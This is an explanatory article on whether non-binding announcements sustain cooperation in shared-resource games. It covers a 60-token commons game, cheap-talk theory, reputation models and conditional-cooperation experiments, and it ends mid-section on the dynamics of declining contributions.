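# Conditional cooperation in shared-resource dilemmas when players can announce their intentions: evidence from commons experiments

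## What a shared-resource dilemma is and what an announcement can add

A shared-resource dilemma arises when several people draw on the same resource, each of them gains by taking more, and all of them lose if everyone does so. This can happen with fishing grounds, groundwater basins, forests and pastures. Economists and psychologists study the problem with small games played for money, in which many people hold back if they expect the others to do the same. These players would have less to guess about if everyone announced beforehand how much they meant to take, although a player could still announce one amount and take another. Standard game theory gives little reason to expect announcements that nobody can enforce to protect a resource, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

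### A game with sixty tokens

Three players share a pool of 60 tokens. Each decides, without seeing what the others choose, how many tokens to take, from none up to 20. A token that a player takes pays that player 10 cents and pays the others nothing. A token left in the pool pays 5 cents to every player, including the one who could have taken it. The game comes from Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, who used it in an online experiment on pledges. If player *i* takes $w_i$ tokens, that player earns, in cents,

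$$\pi_i = 10\,w_i + 5\,(60 - w_1 - w_2 - w_3).$$

A player who takes one token gains 10 cents and gives up the 5 cents it would have paid her in the pool, so she comes out 5 cents ahead. The other two players lose 5 cents each, which leaves the group 5 cents poorer. This holds for every token, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about her own earnings takes all 20. If all three players do this, they empty the pool and earn 200 cents each, when they would have earned 300 each by leaving it alone.

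The table gives one player's earnings when everybody takes either nothing or the full 20.

| The other two players | Earnings from taking 0 | Earnings from taking 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 0 | 300 cents | 400 cents |
| One takes 0, one takes 20 | 200 cents | 300 cents |
| Both take 20 | 100 cents | 200 cents |

In every row, taking everything earns a player 100 cents more than holding back, which makes it a dominant strategy. When all three players take everything, they reach the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. A player who would be content with 300 cents risks getting only 100 if she holds back and nobody else does (bottom row).

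The dilemma persists with other amounts as long as taking a token earns a player more than she would get from leaving it in the pool (here 10 cents against 5) but less than the group as a whole would get (15 cents).

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's cases

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it brings in, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. So each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would mainly benefit the people who ignored them, and he concluded that users of a commons need some form of coercion, ideally one they have agreed to. Many readers drew the simpler lesson that governments must step in.

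The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with evidence from case studies. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. No government managed any of the fishing groups, yet 33 of the 44 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Ostrom thought the standard models were wrong to treat resource users like prisoners in separate cells, because real users can talk to each other and change their rules. She granted that the models' gloomy prediction is fairly accurate where people don't know one another and can't communicate effectively.

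Ostrom's cases leave open how much talking contributed to their success, because the users in every self-organised system had also set up ways to monitor one another and penalise rule-breakers. Hardin's herders have neither talk nor enforcement. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to find a pure case in which people can tell each other what they intend but cannot enforce it. The 2015 Paris Agreement comes fairly close. As Goeschl and Soldà point out, countries declare their intended emissions in public, and the other parties cannot enforce the declarations.

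### Giving, leaving and harvesting

The 60-token game is a maintenance game, in which the shared account starts full and players choose how much to take out. Laboratories more often run public-goods games, in which players choose how much to put into a shared account that benefits everyone. To convert the 60-token game into a public-goods game, an experimenter can give each player 20 tokens of her own, worth 10 cents each if she keeps them, and have every token she contributes pay 5 cents to each of the three players. Someone who contributes $c$ tokens keeps $20 - c$ and earns exactly what she would have earned by taking $20 - c$ tokens from the full pool, so the two games have the same payoffs.

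People play the giving and taking versions differently. In *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) had about 700 American online participants play one version or the other in groups of four, with matching incentives. Participants who could give contributed 52% of their tokens, while those who could take left 39% in the account. The taking version also produced more free riders and fewer people who matched the behaviour of others.

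Part of the reason may be how people judge one another. Gächter and colleagues asked separate participants to rate the kindness of other players' choices. They rated leaving the account untouched as less kind than contributing everything, although both affect everyone's earnings identically, and they rated taking everything as less unkind than giving nothing. If people see restraint as less kind than giving, they will probably cooperate less in response to it. So an experiment in which people pledge to give could easily overstate the effect of pledges to take less.

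A common-pool resource has different payoffs from a public good. It is hard to keep people out of either one, but a common-pool resource also shrinks as each person takes from it. Economists call this rivalry. For example, a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. The tokens left in the 60-token pool are not rival, because each one pays all three players 5 cents and one player's payment doesn't reduce another's. Gächter and colleagues also leave rivalry out of their games to isolate the conflict between private and collective interest.

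In the usual laboratory version of a common-pool resource, players put effort into a shared resource and divide the yield in proportion to effort. A player who supplies $x_i$ of the total effort $X$ receives

$$\frac{x_i}{X}\,F(X),$$

where the total yield $F(X)$ rises at first and then falls as the group overworks the resource. The return on a unit of effort, $F(X)/X$, therefore drops as others put in more and recovers when they put in less. In the 60-token game the temptation is a flat 5 cents a token, whatever the others do. In a fishery it grows when the others hold back, so that a purely selfish fisher who hears that the rest of the fleet plans to stay in port has just learned that the fishing will be good.

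Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, compared a public-goods game with a common-pool game that had the same best joint outcome but a different equilibrium. In both games, groups started fairly close to the best joint outcome, then moved quickly to the equilibrium of the game they were playing. This is a good reason not to apply results from a public-goods game directly to a fishery. Another is that the 60-token pool is full again at the start of each round, whereas an overfished stock stays depleted into the next season.

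### Who holds back, and on what condition

Restraint means taking less from the shared resource than would maximise one's own payoff, which in the 60-token game means taking fewer than 20 tokens. To find out who shows restraint and when, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the strategy method. They asked each player in a public-goods game how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, then paid one randomly chosen player in each group according to those answers. This method separates how a person wants to respond to the others' behaviour from what that person guesses the others will do.

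In the 60-token game, the form would have 21 rows, one for each average that the other two players might take, from 0 to 20. A conditional cooperator takes less when he or she expects others to take less, and might write 0 next to 0, 10 next to 10 and 20 next to 20. A free rider takes the most whatever others do, and writes 20 in every row. Both labels describe a pattern of choices, whatever the motive. Fischbacher and colleagues say conditional cooperation could come from altruism, dislike of inequality or reciprocity, or could be a motive in its own right.

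Suppose all three players are conditional cooperators who take exactly what they expect the others to take on average. If each expects 15, each takes 15 and earns 225 cents. If each expects 0, each takes nothing and earns 300 cents. The difference in expectations alone costs each player 75 cents. If the players could credibly announce to each other "I will leave it alone", they might move from the first case to the second.

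Suppose one of the three is instead a free rider, who also says that she will leave the pool alone. If the other two believe her, they take nothing and earn 200 cents each, while she takes 20 and earns 400. The other two know that a free rider has every reason to say the same thing as an honest player.

### Kinds of message

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. Examples include "we all make three dollars if nobody touches the pool" and any statement of plans that the speaker is free to ignore. These messages don't change the game's payoffs, but if listeners act on them, everyone's earnings change. Farrell and Rabin also separate talk about what the speaker knows (how many fish are on the reef) from talk about what the speaker plans to do.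 The terms that follow concern only talk about plans.

- An announcement is any non-binding statement of what one intends to take or give: "I'll go easy on the pool this time."
- A pledge is an announcement of a specific amount: "I will take 5 tokens." It need not be generous, and a player who states 20 has also made a pledge.
- A promise is an announcement worded as a commitment: "I promise to take no more than 5." The payoffs are the same as after a bare pledge. If a promise works better, it must work through the speaker's reluctance to break her word or the listeners' belief in that reluctance.
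- A conditional offer is a commitment that takes effect only if enough others match it or approve it: "Hold me to 0 tokens if both of you accept the same limit."

Published papers use these words more loosely. Goeschl and Soldà, for instance, describe pledges as typically containing promises of cooperation.

Saying "I'll hold back if you do" is only an announcement. A conditional offer also needs a rule or a referee that carries it out once the others have accepted. Unlike talk alone, this changes the incentives, so a selfish player can accept a limit of 0 at no risk. If the other two accept as well, she earns 300 cents. If either refuses, the limit binds nobody, and she can take her 20 tokens and earn at least 200, as she would have done anyway.

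### Intentions and records

A group can learn what a player intends to do or what she has already done. She announces an intention when she says "I will take 5". A screen that shows the group she took 18 last round reveals her past behaviour, whether or not she says anything. Wilson and Sell (1997), in *Liar, Liar*, treat individual reputation and communication before play as separate routes to cooperation in a repeated public-goods game.

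A player can announce "5" for free, while building a record of taking 5 tokens when 20 were possible means giving up 15 tokens at a net 5 cents each, or 75 cents a round. A record is therefore harder to fake, but it concerns a different occasion. As Goeschl and Soldà note, players may decide that someone's conduct in another setting is a poor guide to how that person will act in the current dilemma.

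Repeated experiments tend to mix the effect of announcements with the effect of seeing what players did in earlier rounds. In each of the five rounds that Goeschl and Soldà ran, players saw one another's pledges before taking, and everyone's pledges, takings and earnings afterwards. From the second round on, they could judge each new pledge by whether earlier ones had been kept. Some of the apparent effect of announcements over several rounds may therefore come from the record of past behavior. Separating the two requires a comparison group that sees the same record of past takings but cannot announce anything.

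### What "without enforcement" rules out

Small changes to the 60-token game would make pledges binding in practice. A fine of 6 cents on every token taken beyond the pledge would be enough, because the net gain from a token is only 5 cents. A contract would also work if each player put down a deposit of more than 100 cents and lost it if she broke her pledge, since a player can gain at most 100 cents by taking 20 tokens instead of 0. If breaking a pledge could get a player excluded from the next round, she would be risking at least 200 cents to gain 100.

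Punishment by fellow players belongs on the same list, even when no court or official enforces it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that players punished free riders heavily even though punishing cost them money and brought them no material benefit. When players expect such punishment, keeping a pledge can become the profitable choice, and the experiment no longer isolates the effect of the announcement.

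Without enforcement, players can still feel guilt, embarrassment or the wish to look decent. They can also retaliate if the group plays more than one round. Suppose one player pledges to take 0 but takes 20, while the other two take nothing. She earns 400 cents and they earn 200 each. If all three take 20 in the next round, the other two still earn 200 each, but her earnings fall from 400 to 200.

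## Theory: when a statement of intent should change what people take

Standard theory assumes that players care only about their own earnings and know this about one another. If such players share the 60-token pool, their announcements should have no effect.

In a single round, a statement of intent should not change what anyone takes, because taking 20 tokens pays best whatever anyone has said. Repeating the game doesn't change this if the players know which round is the last. Suppose they play five. In the fifth round, there are no later rounds to affect, so everyone takes 20. In the fourth, everyone can foresee this and knows that nothing they do now will change it, so they take 20 again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the third, second and first rounds. Threats don't help either, because a player who warns "if you take more than 5 today, I'll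 empty my share tomorrow" was going to do that tomorrow anyway.

Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, point out that players who all know each other to be money-maximisers gain nothing even by lying. A liar announces "0" in the hope that somebody will believe her, and in this group nobody could. She has no reason to choose one number over another, so announcements should be random. If real announcements show a pattern, at least some players must think that the others are not all money-maximisers.

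Two features of the game do the work here, the known last round and the dominant strategy, and changing either one gives talk something to do even among selfish players. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $d$ of another, and that each player leaves the pool alone until somebody takes a token, then takes 20 for good. Keeping to this rule earns 300 cents a round. Breaking it earns 400 once and 200 a round from then on. Keeping to it pays at least as well if

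$$\frac{300}{1-d} \ge 400 + \frac{200\,d}{1-d},$$

which simplifies to $d \ge 1/2$. Taking 20 in every round is still an equilibrium too, so the players could use a conversation to settle on the better one.

When a project needs a minimum total contribution, players no longer have a dominant strategy. Costa and Moreira (2012), in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision*, analysed two players who each privately know what such a project is worth to them, where neither would pay for it alone. For some distributions of these values, nobody contributes without talk, but exchanging "yes" or "no" can get the project funded some of the time. Richer messages add nothing in their model, because players would understate the project's value to them to leave more of the bill to their partner. In their laboratory test, people contributed even without talk, and messages mainly reduced wasted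 contributions but did not make projects succeed more often.

### Two tests for a statement of intent

Farrell and Rabin show that every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore all messages and speakers therefore send uninformative ones. They don't take this equilibrium very seriously when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

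They offer two tests. A statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks her listeners believe it. It is self-signalling if she wants them to believe it if and only if it is true. In their example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and must choose a restaurant. Susan's statement "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests. If Roberto believes it, he will go there, so Susan will want to go there too, and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

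A player who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the statement "I will take 0 tokens." If the other two believe her and take nothing, she earns 400 cents by taking 20 tokens and only 300 by taking none. She also has a reason to make the statement whatever she plans to do, since each token the others leave in the pool pays her 5 cents. The others have no financial reason to respond, because even a player who fully believes her earns more by taking 20.

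The harder case is a statement that passes one test and fails the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann described it in 1990 with a version of the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin retell with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8, because she has no competition for the rabbits. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing because if Artemis thinks that Calliope believes her, she does best to hunt stag. But Artemis would like Calliope to believe it even if she means to hunt rabbits, since her catch rises from 7 to 8 if Calliope hunts stag. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Trusting it is risky for Calliope, since stag is her better choice only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will also hunt stag is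 above 7/8.

*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes the disagreement that followed. The economist Joseph Farrell held that listeners should believe any self-committing statement, whereas Aumann required it to be self-signalling as well. Farrell also thought the order of events mattered. Aumann's objection is compelling if Artemis has already chosen her prey when she speaks, but if she speaks before choosing, she may reason that Calliope will believe her and so she should hunt stag.

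Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas on 252 people in Barcelona. Without messages, players chose the equivalent of stag 35% of the time, and both did so in 16% of pairs. In the message condition, one player in each pair, the sender, marked an intended move on a slip of paper before both chose. Senders announced stag in 315 of 330 cases, and both players then chose it in 282 of those 315. When senders had to choose their move before writing the slip, both players chose stag only 38% of the time, and groups differed widely. In one group, players followed every announcement of stag, while in another they followed 3 of 46.

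Aumann's argument was therefore a poor forecast of behaviour when people spoke before they chose, although its logic was sound. But Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person game in which defecting pays best whatever the other player does. There, 71 of 90 senders announced the cooperative move, but only 7 of those 71 made it, and receivers mostly ignored the messages. Messages were nearly useless in this game, which has the same incentives as the 60-token pool, even though they had worked almost perfectly in a stag hunt.

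An invitation to share restraint over many rounds is closer to the stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin discuss two rival firms, one of which says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is self-committing if each firm will punish cheating by returning to full production and neither discounts the future too heavily. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output for a while. The same holds for two fishing crews. Their proposal would be self-signalling only if cheating caused a breakdown that left the cheat worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated.

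### A cost of taking more than the others

Farrell and Rabin remark in a footnote that people often play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes as though it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player does and not otherwise. The 60-token game can show what this does to announcements. Let $m$ be the average that the other two players take, and suppose a player suffers a cost of $k$ cents for each token she takes above it. The cost might be guilt, or a dislike of being the greedy one. Her payoff becomes

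$$U_i = 10\,w_i + 5\,(60 - w_1 - w_2 - w_3) - k\,\max(0,\; w_i - m).$$

Each extra token up to the others' average, $m$, still brings her a net 5 cents, so she takes at least $m$. Each token beyond that brings her $5 - k$. If $k$ is below 5, she still goes on to take 20. If $k$ is above 5, her best choice is now to match the others and take exactly $m$.

When all three players are like this, every equal level of taking from 0 to 20 is an equilibrium, because if everyone takes $w$, nobody wants to take more or less. No unequal outcome is stable, because the player who takes most is above the others' average and wants to take less. At a common level $w$, each player earns $300 - 5w$ cents, so they all prefer the equilibrium at 0. An announcement such as "Let's all take nothing" can help them reach it by singling out one equilibrium among many. If everyone believes the announcement, nobody wants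 to depart from it.

Aumann's objection still holds for part of the range of $k$. Consider a player who has settled on 15 tokens while the other two take less. If each of them leaves one more token in the pool, she gains 10 cents, but she also moves one token further above their average, which bothers her as much as losing $k$ cents. When $k$ is between 5 and 10, she is better off overall, so she wants them to hold back even though she won't. Her statement is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling, as in the stag hunt. When $k$ is above 10, the discomfort outweighs the money, so she prefers the others to take as much as she does and has no wish to mislead them.

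She also has to be confident enough. Suppose she thinks that both of the others will take 0 with probability $p$ and that both will take 20 otherwise. An extra token always earns her a net 5 cents and costs her $k$ only if the others have held back, so she takes nothing if $pk > 5$, that is, if

$$p > \frac{5}{k}.$$

A player with $k = 6$ must be at least 83% sure that the others will cooperate before doing the same, while a player with $k = 20$ needs to be only 25% sure. An announcement that raises $p$ from 50% to 70% changes the behaviour of a player with $k = 8$, whose threshold is 62.5%, but not that of the other two, because $p$ stays below the first player's threshold and was already above the second's. This is one reason to expect the same message to work in some groups and fail in others.

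Cooperation is harder to sustain in a real fishery than in this pool, because the gain from taking more grows as others take less. Suppose an extra day's fishing gains a crew 4 cents when the whole fleet is out and 12 cents when the rest stay in port. With $k = 8$, the crew would match moderate restraint by the others but would fish the extra day if they all stayed in port. A promise to stop fishing could therefore be less credible than a promise to cut back somewhat.

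### A cost of breaking one's word

People may also dislike going back on what they have said, whether or not they care about matching anyone. Let $a_i$ be the amount a player announced, and let her lose $\ell$ cents for each token she takes beyond it:

$$U_i = 10\,w_i + 5\,(60 - w_1 - w_2 - w_3) - \ell\,\max(0,\; w_i - a_i).$$

If $\ell$ is above 5, each token she takes beyond the amount she announced leaves her worse off, so she takes exactly that amount. Her statement is self-committing regardless of what the others do or believe.

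That makes her keep her word, but it doesn't make her take less, since she still chooses what to announce. If her announcement won't affect the others, she does best to announce 20 and take 20. Suppose instead that the other two are matchers who will end up taking whatever amount she announces. Each token she gives up costs her a net 5 cents but leads each matcher to leave one more token in the pool, which earns her 10 cents in total. She will therefore announce 0 and take 0. If one of the two is a free rider who always takes 20, the remaining matcher takes the average of 20 and the amount she announces, and so leaves only half a token more for each one she gives up. That earns her 2.5 cents, less than the 5 cents she loses, so she goes back to announcing 20.

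The two costs reinforce each other in a player who has both. Someone who has said "0", and who believes with probability $p$ that the others will also take nothing, keeps her word if

$$pk + \ell > 5.$$

With $k = 6$ and no dislike of lying, she must be 83% sure that the others will keep their word before she keeps hers. A dislike of lying of $\ell = 2$ is far too small to make her keep her word by itself, but it lowers that threshold to 50%. If everyone knows that the others also dislike lying, each has more reason to expect them to keep their word. A modest reluctance to lie could therefore matter a good deal in a group of near-matchers.

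Charness cites a theoretical result suggesting that even a tiny discomfort at sending a false signal would be enough to get both players to hunt stag, because a liar who hunts rabbits gets at most 8, while an honest stag hunter can get 9. Such a small discomfort would do much less to deter a determined liar in the 60-token game. A free rider who says "0", is believed by two matchers and takes 20 ends up with $400 - 20\ell$, which is more than the honest 300 for any $\ell$ below 5.

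Charness's prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how reluctant people are to break their word when they gave it on an anonymous slip of paper. Keeping it meant giving up 30 to 60 pesetas, about 20 to 40 US cents at the time, and 64 of the 71 senders who had announced cooperation broke their word. People may be much more reluctant to break a face-to-face promise, but that is an empirical question.

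### One free rider among matchers

Suppose a group has two matchers and one free rider who takes 20 in every round, and all three begin by announcing that they will take 0. The matchers believe the announcements and take nothing in the first round. In every later round, each matcher takes the average of what the other two players took in the previous round.

| Round | Each matcher takes | Free rider takes | Tokens left in the pool | Each matcher earns | Free rider earns |
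|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 200 cents | 400 cents |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 200 cents | 300 cents |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 200 cents | 250 cents |
| 4 | 17.5 | 20 | 5 | 200 cents | 225 cents |

In each round the matchers close half of the remaining gap, so the amount they take approaches 20 and the pool drains towards empty. Only the free rider in this group has acted in bad faith, and two of the three would have been content to take nothing indefinitely.

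The matchers earn 200 cents in every round, because what each gains by taking more she loses when the other does the same. Only the free rider earns less as the matchers take more. An observer who saw only how much each player took might conclude that greed had spread, even though the matchers' preferences hadn't changed.

How often this happens depends on the share $f$ of free riders in the population. If groups form at random, a group of three contains no free riders with probability $(1-f)^3$. A matcher who knows $f$ but can't tell which players are free riders must also allow for the risk in advance. Announcements don't help her identify them, because free riders say "0" too. The chance that both of the others will hold back is $(1-f)^2$, and she takes nothing only if $k(1-f)^2 > 5$.

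| Share of free riders | Chance that a group of three has none | Matching cost needed for a matcher to take nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 5.5 cents |
| 10% | 73% | 6.2 cents |
| 20% | 51% | 7.8 cents |
| 30% | 34% | 10.2 cents |
| 50% | 13% | 20 cents |

If the matchers' cost is below the figure in the last column, restraint breaks down even in groups with no free riders. Each matcher takes a little more as insurance, expects the others to do the same, and so takes still more.

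Larger groups fare worse because they are more likely to include a free rider. If 10% of players are free riders, a group of ten has only a 35% chance of containing none. One free rider raises the average less in a group of ten, so taking increases more slowly, but matchers who follow the average exactly still end up taking 20. Since Gächter and colleagues found more free riders in the taking version of their game than in the giving version, the lower rows of the table may be the relevant ones for a commons.

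### Free riders who wait

The free rider in that example could earn more in a repeated game by waiting. Suppose the matchers take nothing until they see somebody take tokens, and then respond as in the table. If three rounds remain and she starts taking 20 at once, she earns 400, 300 and 250 cents, or 950 in all. If she holds back for one round, she earns 300, 400 and 300, or 1,000. With two rounds left, she earns 700 either way. So she does best to behave like a matcher until the last round or two.

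Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small suspicion is enough to produce this kind of imitation among players who are in fact selfish. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Each earns 1 in a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. A lone defector earns $a$, which is more than 1, and a lone cooperator earns $b$, which is below 0. One player, Column, thinks there is a small probability $\delta$ that the other, Row, is not selfish and can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Column's previous move.

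If Row ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not, he gives himself away. Backward induction then applies in full, and both players earn nothing from that point on. As long as Row keeps up the act, Column has a reason to cooperate too, because he may be facing a real tit-for-tat player and can lose only one bad round by finding out. With many rounds to go, Row's reputation is worth more to him than the single payoff $a$. Kreps and colleagues prove that he imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than

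$$\frac{2a - 4b + 2\delta}{\delta}$$

rounds remain. They also show that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has a ceiling that depends on $\delta$ but not on the length of the game. A long enough game is therefore mostly cooperative.

A game may need many rounds to be "long enough". A two-player game that pays 400, 300, 200 and 100 cents in the same pattern as the 60-token pool has $a = 2$ and $b = -1$ on this scale. With $\delta$ at 10%, the formula gives 82 rounds, so it doesn't guarantee cooperation in an experiment of five or ten rounds. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and cooperation may survive much closer to the end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

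The model is more believable in one respect than strict backward induction, which requires a player to expect defection in the next round from someone who has cooperated in every round so far (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

Players in the tit-for-tat model don't need to announce their intentions. But Kreps and colleagues also consider a variant in which each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, which is close to having a matching cost above 5 cents. In one equilibrium of this game, the players cooperate until the last few rounds, and in another they defect throughout. They reach the cooperative equilibrium only if each expects the other to aim for it, and announcing their intentions to each other could create that expectation.

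A patient free rider tells the truth for most of the game. She says "0" and takes 0 each round, so she builds the same record as a matcher. Bochet and Putterman expect some players to use announcements to "set up" their group before they take advantage of it. A long record of kept pledges is therefore good evidence about the next round when many rounds remain, but rather poor evidence about the last round.

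### Intentions that others can read

All these difficulties arise because what people say can differ from what they intend. The philosopher David Gauthier asked what would happen if others could partly see a person's intentions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when doing so benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps it even when breaking it would benefit her more, provided she expects others to cooperate too. Mintoff stresses this condition in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993). The constrained maximiser estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if she expects to end up better off than if nobody did.

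Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Whether it pays to be a constrained maximiser depends on how well they can. Take pairs of players with payoffs of 300 cents each if both hold back, 200 each if neither does, and 400 and 100 if only one does. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and both hold back with probability $s$; otherwise neither does. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability $e$; otherwise both take everything. The average earnings are

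$$\text{constrained: } 200 + 100\,rs - 100\,(1-r)\,e, \qquad \text{straightforward: } 200 + 200\,re.$$

The constrained maximiser does better if

$$\frac{s}{e} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they get fooled. If only a fifth are, the ratio must exceed six. Because the condition gets easier to meet as constrained maximisers become more common, the disposition may leave people better off in a cooperative community and worse off in a selfish one. Conversation before the game helps if it makes sincere people easier to recognise, and does harm if it mainly helps insincere people sound sincere.

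The main objection is that a constrained maximiser has no rational reason to carry out her intention once she has convinced her partner and the partner is certain to hold back. She would then earn 400 by taking everything and only 300 by carrying out her intention. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics reply that the benefits came from having the disposition, or seeming to have it, and that she would do better still to drop it at the last moment. This reply is hard to answer if she can change her mind. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that after allowing for constrained maximisers who exploit each other by accident, Gauthier's case works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

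The objection no longer holds if the intention is a mechanism that its owner can't override. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed this case, which he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program to play for her, and every program can read the text of the others before it acts. In the 60-token game, all three players could submit this program: "If the other two programs are identical to this one, take 0; otherwise take 20." They would then earn 300 cents each. If one player submits anything else, the other two programs take 20 and she can earn at most 200 cents, so nobody gains by switching, even though all three care only about money.

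The program that states the intention also carries it out, so the statement is no longer cheap talk. It is a conditional offer that needs no enforcement beyond the computer that runs the programs. The players still have to agree on which programs to submit, because there are several equilibria. In one, all three programs always take 20. In another, the programs enforce a lopsided bargain in which two players take 0 and the third takes 10. This is an equilibrium because the players earn 250, 250 and 350 cents, and each would get only 200 if the arrangement broke down.

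Requiring identical text is also fragile, because a single extra space would make two programs defect when they would otherwise have cooperated. The philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier studied programs that read and run one another instead of merely comparing text. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some pairs of these programs never reach a decision. If one copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite, each waits for the other forever. Danielson wrote a workable approximation of Gauthier's constrained maximiser that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. He also wrote a second, harsher program, which cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. It did as well as the first against those opponents and earned more against unconditional cooperators, because it defected against them.

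## Experiments without talk: how many people match the restraint of others

Whether an announcement can protect a shared pool depends on how many players want to match what the others do, and how closely. Economists have measured both in experiments where players can't send each other messages. Most of these are public-goods games, in which players give to a shared account rather than limit what they take from one.

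### The table of 21 answers

Fischbacher and colleagues put 44 Zurich students into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost a student a net 0.6 tokens and paid the group 1.6 in total. The students knew they would play only once.

Each student made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had chosen. One was a single contribution, which the experimenters called unconditional. For the other, the student filled in the table, stating how much to contribute for each average, rounded to whole tokens, that the other three might contribute.

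When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution was taken from her table, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions. Suppose the four unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the student who wrote 10 is picked. The other three gave 6 on average, so the experimenters look up 6 in her table. If her entry for 6 is 5, she contributes 5 tokens, the project receives 23, and she earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2 tokens.

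Any row could be the one that counted, so students had a financial reason to fill in every row truthfully. Someone who wants to keep as much as possible should write 0 in all 21. Ordinary play can't distinguish this person from a conditional cooperator who expects the others to give nothing, since both give nothing. Playing only once also removes a free rider's motive to cooperate early and exploit the group later.

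### How many people match

Half of the students, 22 of 44, filled in tables in which they contributed more as the others contributed more. Thirteen wrote 0 in every row. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. One student offered one token in every row, and the last two tables had no clear pattern.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest deviated in their own favour, and 11.9% of the entries in the group's tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

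With 44 students, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not always applied the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free riding was still frequent. Very few people contributed a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did. If the same is true of restraint, very few people will hold back from a shared resource unless they expect others to do the same.

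The share of conditional cooperators who closely match others depends on how participants are classified. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) cites a survey of these studies that classified 38.8% of participants as matching others one for one or nearly so.

The share of people who match others' restraint also depends on the payoffs. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found more conditional cooperation when a player had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the other player more. They concluded that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait". In a fishery, where the gain from taking more grows as others hold back, the share of people who match could be lower than in any of these games.

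### Why cooperation decays

In repeated public-goods games, contributions nearly always start at a moderate level and then fall. To explain this, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, had the same 140 students fill in the table and play ten ordinary rounds. They reshuffled the groups of four after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. In each round, students also guessed the other three's average contribution and earned a little extra for accuracy.

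By the 2001 criteria, 55% of these students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Another 12% had hump-shaped tables, and 10% fitted no type. Half the sessions started with the table and the other half with the ten rounds, and the order had no detectable effect on the tables. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

Expectations followed experience, with a lag. If $b_t$ is what a student expects the others to give in round $t$, and $\bar g_{t-1}$ is what the others gave in the round before, Fischbacher and Gächter's estimate is

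$$b_t = 0.415\,\bar g_{t-1} + 0.569\,b_{t-1} + 0.118.$$

The two main weights add up to nearly 1, so a student's expectation hardly changes if the others give what she expected. Expectations therefore fell because contributions fell, not simply because people grew more pessimistic with time.

Contributions fell because most people match at a discount. The average table in this experiment was close to a straight line:

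$$T(b) = 0.956 + 0.425\,b.$$

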